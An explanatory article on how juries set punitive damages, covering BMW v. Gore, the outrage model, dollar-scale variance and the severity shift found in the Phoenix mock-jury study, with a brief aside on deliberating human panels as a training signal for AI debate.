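# Jury deliberation on punitive damages and the severity shift

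## What are punitive damages, and why study how juries set them?

Punitive damages are money that a defendant in a civil lawsuit pays as punishment, on top of compensation for the harm. In the United States a jury usually sets the amount, and juries can differ widely over much the same conduct. In the early 1990s, two buyers in Alabama sued BMW for repainting new cars damaged before sale and selling them as new without telling the buyers. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none. In *Punitive Damages*, a book of experiments on jury awards, Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues (2002) call the cases identical and say that both went before the same judge in the same court.

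Justice Stevens explained the $4 million punitive award in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996). Dr. Ira Gore paid $40,750.88 for a black sedan and drove it for about nine months before a car detailer noticed that it had been repainted. BMW's policy was not to disclose repairs that cost 3 percent of the car's price or less, and this one had cost $601.37, about 1.5 percent. A former BMW dealer testified that repainting reduced a car's value by about 10 percent, and the jury put Gore's loss at $4,000. BMW had sold 983 repainted cars as new across the country, so Gore multiplied $4,000 by about 1,000 to argue for $4 million in punitive damages, and the jury awarded that amount.

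A few months earlier the jury in the other case, *Yates v. BMW*, had also found fraud and awarded a comparable amount in compensation, but it awarded no punitive damages. That jury had evidence of far more cars, because Yates submitted a bulk exhibit of 5,856 repair bills, while Gore counted only the 983 repairs above $300. The justices called the cases "similar", which is more accurate than "identical". The Alabama Supreme Court, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted, attributed the difference to "the inherent uncertainty of the trial process". The Alabama court cut Gore's award to $2 million because his jury had counted sales in other states. After the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that figure too, the Alabama court offered him $50,000 or a new trial. By then two juries and one state court had named four amounts for much the same conduct: nothing, $50,000, $2 million and $4 million.

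### Compensation, punishment and deterrence

Compensatory damages make up for a concrete loss. Gore's $4,000 covered the value his car had lost, and a court could check that figure against the testimony of someone who knew car prices. Punitive damages are meant chiefly for retribution and deterrence, according to the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), a case that arose from the Exxon Valdez oil spill. They usually require outrageous conduct, meaning gross negligence, reckless indifference to other people's rights, or something worse. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. Such awards date back to at least 1763, when an English judge upheld £300 against a government officer while remarking that perhaps £20 would have covered the personal injury.

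If the purpose of punitive damages is deterrence, their size can be calculated. Suppose a company causes $4,000 of harm to each of ten customers, and only one of them finds out and sues. If the company only has to compensate that customer, it pays $4,000 for $40,000 of harm, so the practice may well be profitable. For the company to bear the full cost, the one successful plaintiff would have to collect $40,000, of which $36,000 is punitive. In general, if the harm is H and a victim recovers with probability p, total damages should be H/p, and the punitive part is H(1/p − 1). If every victim sues and wins, p is 1 and the formula gives zero punitive damages, however vicious the conduct.

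Retribution bases the penalty on how bad the act was, so a spiteful act may deserve a heavy penalty even if it was committed in full public view. Deterrence may require a large multiplier for a minor deception that almost always goes unnoticed, even if it arouses little anger. The two purposes can therefore justify quite different sums for the same defendant.

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed that juries base punitive damages on the chance that the wrongdoing would be detected. In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) doubted that jurors were able or willing to do so, and added that an award can also express a community's outrage. Diamond and Salerno's survey of the research, *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases*, reports that jury instructions leave out the probability of detection even in cases about punitive damages. So jurors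 have to serve at least two aims, deterrence and the expression of outrage, without a rule for weighing them and usually without being told to consider the chance of detection.

### Who sets the amount, and who reviews it

In most American states the jury sets the amount of punitive damages, and then trial and appellate judges review whether it is reasonable. Jurors get little guidance on the amount. In Maryland a judge may tell them that the award should deter the defendant and others, be proportionate to the wrong and to the defendant's ability to pay, and not bankrupt the defendant. These instructions leave a very wide range of possible awards against a large company, though some legislatures have narrowed it. When the U.S. Supreme Court surveyed state law in 2008, Virginia capped punitive awards at $350,000, Ohio limited them in most injury cases to twice the compensation, and Nebraska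 barred them altogether.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits the size of punitive awards. In *Gore*, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to weigh how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of the punitive award to the harm, and the civil penalties for comparable misconduct. It struck down the $2 million award in that case, which was 500 times the $4,000 loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Utah Supreme Court had approved $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court said that few awards much above a single-digit ratio would survive, but again declined to set a fixed limit.

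Such limits let courts reduce very large awards after the fact, but they do little to stop two juries from punishing the same conduct differently within the permitted range. In 2008 the justices called the "stark unpredictability" of punitive awards the real problem, and reasoned that even a bad man should be able to foresee what a course of action might cost him.

In a 1997 article, Sunstein and colleagues give two reasons to be concerned about unpredictable awards. The first is fairness, since people in similar positions should be treated alike. The second is economic, since managers who fear a ruinous verdict may become too cautious about useful activities. The economic argument is weaker because it depends on an assumption about how firms respond to risk. Unpredictable verdicts would not harm a company that could estimate its average liability and cared only about that average. Sunstein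 and colleagues also acknowledge that predictability is only one of several virtues, since predictable awards could still be too high or too low to deter sensibly.

### What a mock jury can show

Court records cannot show whether a gap like the one between Gore and Yates came from differences between the juries or between the cases. Each real case usually goes to only one jury, and no two cases match exactly. Even the best archives hold only a limited number of facts about each trial, so Diamond and Salerno point out that researchers who use them may underestimate how much of the variation the evidence would have explained. The commercial services that collect verdicts from lawyers also publish large awards disproportionately often.

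Jury deliberations are even harder to study. Researchers once taped several real juries, but someone played one of the tapes at a judicial conference, which caused an uproar, and legislators banned recording in the federal courts and most state courts. One research team later got permission to film 50 civil trials and their deliberations in Arizona. Those recordings are valuable for studying how jurors talk, but researchers can't use them to find out what a second jury would have done with the same case.

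A mock jury is a group that researchers recruit to hear a simulated case and give a verdict with no legal effect. Because the case is on paper or video, researchers can present the same one to many groups, and they can assign people to the groups at random. The evidence, the lawyers and the judge's instructions are the same for every group, so differences between the verdicts must come from who was in each group and what they did during deliberation.

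Researchers can also ask each participant to write down an amount in private before anyone speaks. Comparing this predeliberation judgment with the group's verdict measures the effect of the discussion. Real courts do not collect these judgments, and jurors interviewed after a trial may misremember what they first thought. In their book, Sunstein and colleagues drew on more than 600 mock juries and responses from more than 8,000 jury-eligible citizens. They found that discussion raised dollar awards, an effect they named the severity shift.

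Mock juries are less realistic than real ones, partly because mock jurors know that nobody will pay the award. Simulations range from short written summaries to filmed trials with witnesses, closing arguments and participants who are on jury duty that day, and nobody knows how closely any of them mirrors a real jury. Diamond and Salerno are somewhat reassured by evidence that plainer and more elaborate simulations often lead to similar verdicts, but they warn that a thin summary can mislead when it omits something that would have affected the jurors, such as cross-examination. Exxon paid for the 1997 study while fighting a punitive verdict against it. The three researchers disclosed this and wrote that the company bore no responsibility for their analysis or conclusions.

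### Means, medians and the dollar scale

Measuring the effect of discussion requires comparing a verdict with the typical juror's view, and "typical" must be defined carefully when the views are in dollars. If six jurors privately write $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $250,000, $400,000 and $500,000, the mean (the total divided by six) is $250,000. The median is the middle of the ranked figures, which for six jurors is halfway between the third and fourth. Here it is $225,000, close to the mean.

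If the sixth juror writes $20 million instead of $500,000, the mean rises from $250,000 to $3.5 million, almost nine times the highest figure from the other five. The median is still $225,000. A verdict of $1 million would then look like a sharp reduction to someone who starts from the mean, but a more than fourfold increase to someone who starts from the median. Real awards are lopsided in the same way. In one large set of state-court jury verdicts that the U.S. Supreme Court cited in 2008, the median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was 0.62 and the mean was 2.90.

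One juror can raise the mean that much only because the dollar scale has no upper limit. On a rating scale from 0 (no punishment) to 8 (extremely severe punishment), the harshest juror can choose at most 8. If six jurors all start at 4 and one moves to 8, the mean rises from 4 to about 4.7.

The labels on a rating scale also give jurors some common idea of what a high number means. The dollar scale starts at zero but has no upper limit and nothing to mark which sum counts as severe. Two jurors who are equally angry at BMW might write $100,000 and $10 million because they disagree only about how much money it takes to hurt a carmaker. In the 1997 study, Sunstein and colleagues put product-liability cases to 899 people and attributed much of the erratic variation in awards to the difficulty of converting widely shared moral judgments into dollars. Researchers who collect only dollar verdicts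 can therefore mistake a disagreement about money for a moral one, and collecting ratings as well gives them a way to tell the two apart.

These questions about juries also bear on artificial intelligence, because developers train AI systems on human judgments. People compare or score a system's answers, and the developer uses those judgments, called the training signal, to adjust the system to produce more of what scored well. In AI debate, a proposed method of training and oversight, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, whose decision supplies the reward. A developer can measure how often the judge is wrong about arithmetic by checking the decisions against known answers, but there are no known answers to questions of contested values, such as how severely to punish a company for concealing a paint job. If the developer replaces the single judge with a panel that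 deliberates first, the panel's verdict may be harsher than what most of its members had written down in private, and the developer will have no answer key to show which to train on.

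## Why do jurors who agree about the wrong disagree about the dollars?

A juror who sets punitive damages has to judge how severely the defendant deserves punishment and what sum of money would punish that severely. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) examined these two judgments separately in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, the technical account of an experiment they also described in *Assessing Punitive Damages*. The 899 participants were residents of Austin, Texas, who were eligible for jury service. They read short scenarios in which a product had injured someone and the company responsible already owed compensation.

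Each participant judged ten of 28 scenarios. One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, and another rated how severely the company should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named an amount of punitive damages in dollars. About 107 people answered each question for each scenario.

### Similar rankings, scattered awards

People agreed much more in their ratings than in their dollar awards. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, divided the variance in the answers into differences between the cases, differences in how high each person generally answered, and the remainder. If everyone judged the cases alike, differences between the cases would account for all of the variance. They accounted for 49 percent in the punishment ratings, 29 percent in the outrage ratings and 6 percent in the dollar awards. A person's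 dollar award therefore depended far more on who gave it than on what the company had done.

The people who answered in dollars still put the cases in a fairly similar order. When the researchers replaced each person's awards with ranks, from lowest to highest, the share of variance due to the cases rose from 6 to 51 percent. Using logarithms instead, which shrink the gap between huge sums and moderate ones, raised it to 42 percent. The punishment ratings reached 58 percent when ranked, so the two groups agreed almost equally well about which cases were worse. Even with ranking, the cases left over 40 percent of the variance unexplained, so the participants' moral judgments had much in common but were far from unanimous.

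Twelve people are too few to average out differences this large. Kahneman and colleagues tested this with statistical juries. A computer repeatedly drew twelve respondents at random and took the median of their awards as the verdict, with no discussion. On average, the awards of two such juries had a rank correlation of only .42 across the cases, where 1 would mean that both put the cases in the same order and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. The researchers call that unacceptably low. Medians from the full groups of about 107 people were much more stable, with an estimated reliability of .89.

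### From outrage to a dollar amount

The three researchers explained their results with what they called the outrage model. In this model, a juror first feels outrage at the defendant's conduct. That outrage produces punitive intent, the desire to see the defendant punished to some degree. The juror then expresses that intent on the scale the question calls for, such as a rating or a sum of money.

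People consider new information at each step as they move from judging the conduct to choosing a punishment to setting a dollar amount. In one experiment, people found the conduct equally outrageous whether the victim's injuries were mild or severe, but they wanted more punishment and awarded more money when the injuries were severe. The law similarly punishes murder more heavily than attempted murder, even if the two offenders behaved identically.

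Another experiment varied the company's size, for example by giving its annual profits as $10–20 million in one version of a case and $100–200 million in another. Participants awarded substantially more against the larger company, although they did not rate its conduct as more outrageous or as deserving more severe punishment. This is reasonable, since a payment that would severely harm a small firm may hardly affect a large one.

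The average rankings fit this sequence too. Across the 28 cases, outrage correlated .86 with punishment ratings, and punishment ratings correlated .92 with median dollar awards. If outrage affected awards only through the desire to punish, the correlation between outrage and dollars should be about .86 × .92, or .79, and it was .80. Three correlations from one set of cases cannot rule out other models, but the experiments on harm and company size support the same sequence more directly.

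Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, put the model into a formula:

dollar award = outrageousness of the behavior × severity of the harm × translation factor

The translation factor is the number of dollars that stands for one unit of punitive intent. The researchers measured the severity of the harm with ratings from a small group of Princeton students who knew what the injuries were but not how they had happened. They report that the formula predicted the awards in the 28 scenarios quite accurately. Because the terms multiply, doubling either the outrageousness or the harm doubles the award, and conduct that arouses no outrage leads to no punitive award, however severe the injury.

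The formula leaves out the probability of detection, which is central to the economic theory of deterrence. In other research that Sunstein and colleagues summarize, people treated that probability as largely irrelevant to just punishment. People also thought it unfair to punish similar acts differently in different places just because the chances of detection differed.

In later work, Sunstein called this way of judging an "outrage heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people replace the hard question of what penalty would be best with the easier one of how outrageous the conduct was. The shortcut often works, since outrageous acts tend to call for heavy penalties. But if the aim is deterrence rather than retribution, it goes wrong with minor deceptions that companies almost always get away with.

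### Scaling without a modulus

The outrage model explains why awards vary from case to case, but not why two people with the same punitive intent name such different sums. The researchers looked for an explanation in psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a sensation relates to the physical stimulus that causes it.

Psychophysicists measure loudness in two ways. On a category scale, listeners choose from a fixed range that might run from "not loud at all" to "very very loud". On a magnitude scale, they may use any number, but their numbers should be proportional to how loud the sounds seem. The experimenter usually plays a standard tone and assigns it a number, called the modulus. If the modulus is 10, a tone that sounds twice as loud gets a 20. People's magnitude ratings are quite regular. Perceived brightness, for instance, grows roughly with the cube root of a light's physical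 intensity, so a light must be about eight times as intense to look twice as bright. The psychologist S. S. Stevens also used magnitude scales to measure how severe people considered various crimes and punishments.

Without a modulus, listeners still agree fairly well on the ratios between tones, but they have no common starting point. One may call the first tone 10 and another may call it 500, and each then keeps later numbers in proportion to the first. The difference in their numbers doesn't mean that the second person hears everything fifty times as loudly.

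Jurors who set punitive damages are in the same position. Dollars work as a magnitude scale, and nobody gives jurors a reference case with a sum attached. Courts bar lawyers from mentioning what other juries have awarded. The Austin awards also had the statistical features psychophysicists expect from magnitude scales. They were heavily skewed toward high values, and participants with higher average awards also varied their awards more (a correlation of .90).

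Suppose three jurors agree that four injury cases deserve 1, 2, 4 and 8 points of punishment, on a scale with no upper limit. They differ only in how many dollars they think a point is worth.

| Case | Points | Juror A ($10,000 a point) | Juror B ($100,000 a point) | Juror C ($1 million a point) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprained ankle | 1 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Broken wrist | 2 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $2 million |
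| Serious burns | 4 | $40,000 | $400,000 | $4 million |
| Paralysis | 8 | $80,000 | $800,000 | $8 million |

All three jurors rank the cases identically and think the paralysis case is eight times as bad as the sprained ankle. But if juror C alone set the award for the ankle and juror A alone set the award for the paralysis, the person with the sprained ankle would receive $1 million and the paralyzed person $80,000. Taking the median award helps only if different juries have similar members. A jury of two people like A and one like C would award $80,000 for the paralysis, while a jury of two like C and one like A would award $8 million.

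Differences between the cases account for about 19 percent of the variance in these twelve awards. Converting each juror's awards to ranks raises that share to 100 percent, because the jurors all put the cases in the same order. The Austin figure rose from 6 to 51 percent for much the same reason, but it stayed below 100 percent because real people also disagreed about the order.

The researchers found no significant correlation between a person's average award and any of several characteristics, including demographic traits and how much importance the person attached to malice or to the amount of harm. If jurors who use a larger dollar unit really wanted harsher punishment, their awards should correlate with characteristics like these.

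A number people have just seen can also easily influence their estimates. In an experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, participants wrote down the last four digits of their Social Security number, said whether the number of doctors in the local phone book was higher or lower than those digits, and then estimated the number of doctors. People with higher digits gave higher estimates. Jurors usually have few dollar figures to start from, so the amount the plaintiff asks for can influence them in a similar way.

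Still, the choice of a dollar unit is not completely arbitrary, because participants adjusted their awards sensibly to the size of the company. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledged in 1999 that they lacked the data to say how much of the remaining difference between people was meaningful and how much was accidental.

### Agreement between groups and between individuals

Differences between social groups over what deserves punishment don't seem to explain the scatter. In Austin, the average judgments of men and women, of older and younger people, of richer and poorer people, and of white, Hispanic and African-American participants put the injury cases in much the same order.

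The same researchers later found similar agreement in a mock-jury study in Phoenix, Arizona. Across the cases, the average punishment ratings of men and women correlated at .99, and the lowest correlation between any two demographic groups was .81. Texans and Arizonans also agreed closely, with correlations of .90 for punishment ratings and .98 for dollar awards.

These correlations compare averages, so they do not show that individuals agree. Suppose half the men rate a case at 2 and half at 6, and the women split the same way. Both groups average 4, but two people picked at random will be four points apart about half the time. Personal differences cancel out in the average of a large group, but a jury of six or twelve may contain mostly people from one end of the scale.

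The correlation between Texans and Arizonans was higher for dollars than for ratings, even though individual dollar awards in Austin were far more erratic than individual ratings. A correlation also ignores the overall level of the awards. If Arizonans had awarded exactly twice as much as Texans in every case, the correlation would still have been 1. The percentages of variance are therefore a better guide to how much two individual jurors are likely to agree. The group correlations do make it unlikely that awards are erratic mainly because some juries have more women or more wealthy people than others.

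### Comparing different kinds of harm

All 28 Austin scenarios involved physical injuries, which are relatively easy to compare. Ranking an injury against a fraud or pollution is harder. Justice Stephen Breyer explained why the federal commission that wrote sentencing guidelines had not worked out a rational order for all crimes. He suggested that people rank every crime by how much punishment it deserves and compare lists with their friends, and he said the lists don't match.

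In their 2001 paper, Sunstein and colleagues argue that people unknowingly avoid this difficulty by judging a case against others of the same kind. Most people would call an eagle large and a cabin small, although any cabin is bigger than an eagle, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. Similarly, a juror may find a business fraud extremely outrageous because it is much worse than most business frauds, without asking how it compares with injuring a child. The researchers call such judgments category-bound.

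In an early test, 114 people eligible for jury service judged an injury case, a financial case, or both. In the injury case, a child was badly hurt because a child-safety cap was flawed. The financial case was a business fraud. Among people who saw only one case, the median punitive award was $2 million for the injury and $5 million for the fraud. Among those who judged both together, 75 percent awarded more for the injury, and the medians were $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud.

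However, the two cases differed in compensation as well as in the kind of harm. Participants learned that the injured child had already received $500,000 and the fraud victim $10 million. The much larger sum could have raised the punitive award for the fraud when people saw that case alone.

A larger experiment, with 1,035 jury-eligible residents of the Austin area, removed that difference. The compensation was $500,000 in every case, and every defendant was a large company with annual profits of about $150 million. The researchers made three pairs of cases, each with one physical injury and one financial loss. For example, they paired the safety cap case with one in which a company had sold repainted cars as new to a leasing agency. Each participant judged one case on its own, then saw the other case in the pair, said whether its defendant deserved more, less or the same punishment, and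 judged that case too. Some participants answered in dollars and others on a scale from 0 to 8.

Averaged over the three injury cases, the median award was $1 million when people judged the injury first, on its own, and $2.25 million when they judged it after a financial case. The awards for financial harm did not change significantly, so the $10 million in compensation probably explains much of the drop in the smaller experiment, where the fraud award fell to a tenth of its size. The compensation cannot explain the increase in injury awards, and the ratings showed the same pattern as the dollar amounts.

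It is less clear what changed in people's minds. Sunstein and colleagues conclude that the comparison altered the outrage itself. They argue that a word like "severe" can mean different things for different kinds of harm, while a dollar amount means the same thing for all of them. But this argument is hard to reconcile with their own finding that jurors have no fixed idea of how many dollars a given wrong deserves. Someone who has just awarded $1 million for repainted cars may use that figure as a reference point and award more for an injured child simply to keep the two in proportion. The award for the injury would then be higher even if the juror was no angrier about it than before. The experiment also asked participants directly which defendant deserved more punishment, which may have prompted some of them to distinguish between cases they would otherwise have treated alike.

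Jurors who agree within one category of cases may still produce awards that don't make sense across categories. Sunstein and colleagues think side-by-side judgments are usually better, because people see more of what matters and tend to trust their own conclusions more. But they do not recommend showing juries a few cases for comparison, because any small selection would be arbitrary and a lawyer who knew about these experiments could push an award up or down by choosing the right kind of case. They also doubt that people have consistent moral intuitions for such comparisons to bring out, since preferences often form only when someone asks about them and depend on what else is in view.

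## Does discussion raise the amount a jury awards?

The statistical juries in the Austin study never discussed a case. The researchers used the median as each jury's verdict because earlier work suggested that it predicts a group's verdict well. In the larger Phoenix study, juries did deliberate. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) reports that their dollar verdicts were systematically higher than the median of the amounts the jurors had written down beforehand, an effect called the severity shift.

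A year earlier, the same researchers had drawn a somewhat different conclusion from the same juries in a working paper, *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* (1999). Exxon supported this research too.

### The Phoenix experiment

A survey firm recruited and paid 3,048 people eligible for jury service, who formed 509 mock juries. The main experiment used 480 of these juries. The other 29 came from a pilot test, and the researchers kept them because the materials changed very little after the pilot. Six juries had five members because too few people turned up, and the rest had six.

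Each jury in Phoenix considered only one case, so jurors, unlike the participants in Austin, had no other case to compare it with. There were 15 cases, all involving personal injuries, and about 34 juries considered each one. Ten were fuller versions of the Austin scenarios and five were new. In one, molten sulphur injured a seaman when its container failed, and in another, a shopper fell when an escalator suddenly stopped.

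In *Glover v. General Assistance*, a child swallowed a large quantity of allergy medicine and had to stay in the hospital. Participants who considered the case read it and the instructions, and also watched a video of a professional actor reading them aloud. The text included a paragraph of closing argument for each side. The company already owed $200,000 in compensation and made $100–200 million a year in profit. These two figures were the same in all 15 cases, so they could not have made some awards higher than others.

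Before any discussion, each participant privately answered one of two questions. Some named an amount of punitive damages in dollars. Others rated how severely the company should be punished, on a scale from 0 (none) to 8 (extremely severe), where 4 meant "substantial". Both questions mentioned punishment and deterrence and stated that the compensation did not count as punishment. The six jurors then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous answer in the same form, either dollars or a rating.

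The juries then repeated the procedure with the other scale. Those that had started with dollars now gave a punishment rating, and those that had started with the rating now set a dollar award. Jurors again answered privately first, then discussed the case for up to 30 minutes. This gave the researchers both a dollar award and a punishment rating from most juries, along with the private judgments that preceded each. A drawback is that jurors had already discussed the case once before giving their second private answers. However, the order of the two tasks made no significant difference to the verdicts.

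The materials still contained far less than a real trial would. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, objects that the simulated trials in this research program were very brief and that the defense never proposed its own damages figure.

Many of the 509 juries ran out of time. Considering the same cases, 48 juries failed to agree on a rating and 93 failed to agree on a dollar amount. The researchers analyzed the 401 juries that reached both verdicts, so that any difference between ratings and dollar amounts could not come from comparing different juries. They report finding the same pattern when they included every available verdict, though that check could not cover the juries that never agreed.

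### Whether to punish at all

A jury has to decide whether to award any punitive damages before deciding how much. In Phoenix, juries almost always followed their initial majority on this question. Damages were awarded by 98 percent of the juries in which most jurors had privately written an amount above zero, and by 4 percent of those in which most had written zero.

So a minority hardly ever won the argument, whichever side it was on. Discussion did not make these juries noticeably more willing to punish, and a statistical jury would nearly always have reached the same result, because the median is zero whenever most jurors write zero. Of the 401 juries, 330 awarded some money and 71 awarded none. Consistent with this, juries that agreed on a punishment rating of 0 awarded an average of $239, so nearly all of them must have awarded nothing.

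In three of the 15 cases, both the median participant and the median jury awarded nothing. One was the escalator case. In another, an elderly woman hurt her back while following an exercise video, and in the third, a small child playing with matches was burned when the child's pajamas caught fire. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of the researchers' 2002 book, Feigenson (2003) suggests that such results might temper the impression from another experiment in the book that juries are too eager to punish. He adds that the book describes each Phoenix case in only one sentence, which makes it hard to tell why jurors chose not to punish some of the defendants.

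### How severe the punishment should be

On the rating scale, the juries' verdicts were higher than the individual judgments in severe cases and lower in mild ones. The table shows mean ratings and median dollar awards for seven of the 15 cases, as Schkade and colleagues reported them in 1999.

| Case | Rating, individuals | Rating, juries | Award, individuals | Award, juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
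| Reynolds (molten sulphur) | 5.52 | 5.83 | $1.5 million | $10 million |
| Glover (allergy medicine) | 5.15 | 5.28 | $1 million | $4 million |
| West (faulty wheelchair lift) | 4.54 | 5.42 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Crandall (train hits car) | 4.05 | 4.18 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Sanders (baldness cure) | 2.71 | 2.48 | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Windsor (computer radiation) | 2.56 | 1.93 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
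| Newton (burning pajamas) | 1.10 | 0.77 | $0 | $0 |

In the ten of the 15 cases that individuals had rated most severely, the average rating rose after discussion, and in the other five it fell. Such a clean split would very rarely occur by chance. The researchers put the dividing line at the midpoint of the scale, which is roughly right, although one case below it, with an average of 3.77, also rose. The changes were modest. Most were below half a point, and the largest was a rise of 0.88 in West.

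Psychologists call this a choice shift, meaning that the group's decision is more extreme than its members' typical view beforehand, in the direction they already leaned. The 1999 paper uses the broader term group polarization. Strictly, that term means that members' private views become more extreme after discussion, which the experiment did not measure. After the first discussion, jurors gave their next private answer on the other scale, so their ratings before and after it were not comparable.

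Some of the movement in the table's averages could come from juries ignoring their outliers and settling on the median juror's rating. Ratings in mild cases often bunch near the bottom of the scale, and ratings in severe cases near the top. Suppose six jurors rate a mild case 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 5. Their mean is 1.5 and their median is 1, so if they agree on 1, the verdict is lower than their mean. In a severe case with ratings of 3, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8, the mean is 6.5 and the median is 7, so a jury that settled on its median would appear to have become harsher. But according to the abstract of the 2000 article, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

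### How many dollars to award

Discussion seems to have had its greatest effect on dollar awards that were already large, a different pattern from the ratings. In the five cases with the highest awards, the median award, averaged across the cases, was $750,000 for individuals and $3.7 million for juries. In the middle five it was $380,000 and $800,000, and in the lowest five it was $25,000 and $30,000.

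In the baldness-cure case, juries thought the company deserved slightly less punishment than individuals did, but the median award rose from $75,000 to $100,000. In the computer-radiation case, the rating fell by more than half a point and the median award stayed at $50,000. The same juries gave both the rating and the award in each case, so differences between the people involved cannot explain why the two didn't move together.

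The high end of the awards rose along with the middle. In Glover, about one individual in ten wrote down $10 million or more, while about one jury in ten awarded $50 million or more. The top figure was higher for juries than for individuals in 11 of the 15 cases and lower in one. If juries had only averaged out their members' differences, it should have fallen, because averaging pulls extreme awards toward the middle. The low end of the Glover awards also rose. About nine juries in ten awarded at least $1 million, an amount that only around half of the individuals had reached. This is weaker evidence, because averaging alone would have removed many of the lowest awards.

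All these figures compare everyone who judged a case with all the juries that considered it. A more direct test compares each jury's verdict with its own members' private judgments. Of the 330 juries that awarded money, 83 percent (about 274) awarded more than the median of those judgments. If discussion had no consistent effect on the amount, verdicts should have fallen below the median about as often as above it.

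The researchers left out 108 juries that had hung on the dollars, the rating or both, but including them could not have reversed this result. Even if all 108 had eventually awarded some money and none had exceeded its median, about 63 percent of the awards would still have been above the jury's median.

### Measuring the shift within a jury

Schkade and colleagues devised the deliberation shift measure (DSM) to show how far a verdict was above or below the median. It uses ranks because a few enormous awards would largely determine the result if the distance were measured in dollars. The DSM expresses the distance between the verdict's rank and the median juror's as a percentage of the greatest possible shift in that direction.

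In the researchers' example, six jurors privately write $0, $200,000, $300,000, $500,000, $1 million and $5 million, and then agree on $750,000. The median of the private amounts is $400,000, and three jurors wrote more than that. The verdict is higher than only one of those three amounts, $500,000, so it has moved up one of three possible places, and the DSM is 33 percent.

The same six jurors could have reached other verdicts:

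| Verdict | Jurors above the median whom the verdict passes | DSM |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| $750,000 | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| $2 million | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| $6 million | 3 of 3 | 100% |

Using ranks keeps an extreme juror from distorting the measure. If the harshest juror had written $50 million instead of $5 million, the DSM would still be 33 percent. But the measure also ignores the amount of money involved. Verdicts of $510,000 and $990,000 would both have a DSM of 33 percent, even though one is nearly twice the other. The DSM can show that discussion pushed awards up within many juries, but only the dollar figures show how much more a defendant would have to pay.

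### Verdicts above the harshest juror

A compromise would normally fall between the lowest and highest private judgments, but some of the Phoenix juries awarded more than any of their jurors had wanted before the discussion. The highest private judgment among the six jurors in the example was $5 million, so no average of their judgments could produce an award of $6 million.

The researchers gave several figures for how often a verdict matched or exceeded the highest private judgment. In their 1999 working paper, they put it at 21 percent in the introduction and 20 percent in a footnote. In the summary of a second working paper in 2000, they put it at 27 percent of punitive awards, but in the results section they applied that figure only to the ten most severe cases. The results section is more plausible, because both papers describe the same juries and the 1999 figures cover all of them.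 About one verdict in five is therefore a safer estimate for the whole experiment.

These high verdicts were more common when jurors already wanted severe punishment. Schkade and colleagues grouped the juries by the average of their members' private ratings. The share of juries whose dollar award matched or exceeded their highest member's rose with that average, reaching 100 percent among juries with an average of 7 or more. That last group was probably small, since only 32 juries agreed on a punishment rating of 7 or 8, so the trend across the whole scale is better evidence than the 100 percent figure.

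An award that no juror initially wanted may still be reasonable. During discussion, jurors may have heard a good argument that none of them had considered before, or realized that $1 million would hardly affect a company with profits of at least $100 million a year. The researchers acknowledged in 1999 that, without an independent theory of what awards should be, they could not rule out that discussion had improved them, but they said their evidence gave no positive support for that view. The private median is a baseline for measuring the effect of discussion, and it may be too high or too low.

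### Why the account of small awards changed

In the introduction to the 1999 paper, the researchers wrote that deliberation made large awards much larger and small awards smaller. In 2000, after analyzing the same juries differently, they reported that most non-zero awards rose, including the small ones.

The earlier claim was stronger than the figures in the same paper support. In the five cases with the lowest awards, the median amounts were about the same for individuals and juries, and only the ratings had clearly fallen. The researchers suggested that the dollar awards had not fallen because they could not go below zero, which would mean that discussion made jurors more lenient in mild cases even though the awards did not show it.

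This explanation works only for the three cases in which the median individual had already awarded nothing. The median individual awarded $75,000 in the baldness-cure case and $50,000 in the computer-radiation case, so the juries could have awarded much less. In one case they awarded more, and in the other they awarded the same.

Another comparison in the 1999 paper made mild cases look more extreme than they were. The researchers counted how often a jury's award was equal to or lower than the lowest private judgment among its members. The share rose to 100 percent among juries whose average private rating was below 1. But an award of zero always meets this test, because nobody can write down less than zero. If five jurors write $0, one writes $50,000 and the jury awards nothing, the award meets the test even though discussion has not shifted it from the median private judgment of $0.

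The 2000 analysis avoided this problem by separating the decision to award anything from the choice of an amount. The zero awards mostly reflected juries following their majorities. For juries that awarded money, the researchers compared each verdict with the median of its own members' figures and found that most of the smaller awards were also above that median. Small and zero awards came from different kinds of juries, although they had looked like two degrees of leniency in the earlier paper.

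The change matters because the two accounts make different predictions. If discussion only strengthened jurors' existing views, juries inclined toward mild punishment should lower small awards, and those inclined toward severe punishment should raise large ones. The ratings roughly fit that prediction, but non-zero dollar awards tended to rise in both mild and severe cases. It is also unclear what a jury's "lean" would mean in dollars because, as the researchers acknowledged in 1999, the dollar scale has no midpoint, unlike the rating scale from 0 to 8.

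They also suggested in 1999 that jurors' moral judgments became somewhat more punitive and that the dollar scale amplified this shift, so a small change in rating produced a large change in the award. Their own figures make it doubtful that this explains most of the increase. In the five cases with the highest awards, the average rating rose by only 0.3 of a point, while the typical award became about five times as large. Yet juries that agreed on a rating of 6 had a median award only about twice that of juries that agreed on 5 ($2.75 million against $1.33 million). The comparison is rough, partly because the median did not rise steadily with every point on the scale, but it suggests that a full extra point went with a much smaller increase in the award than the one that followed discussion.

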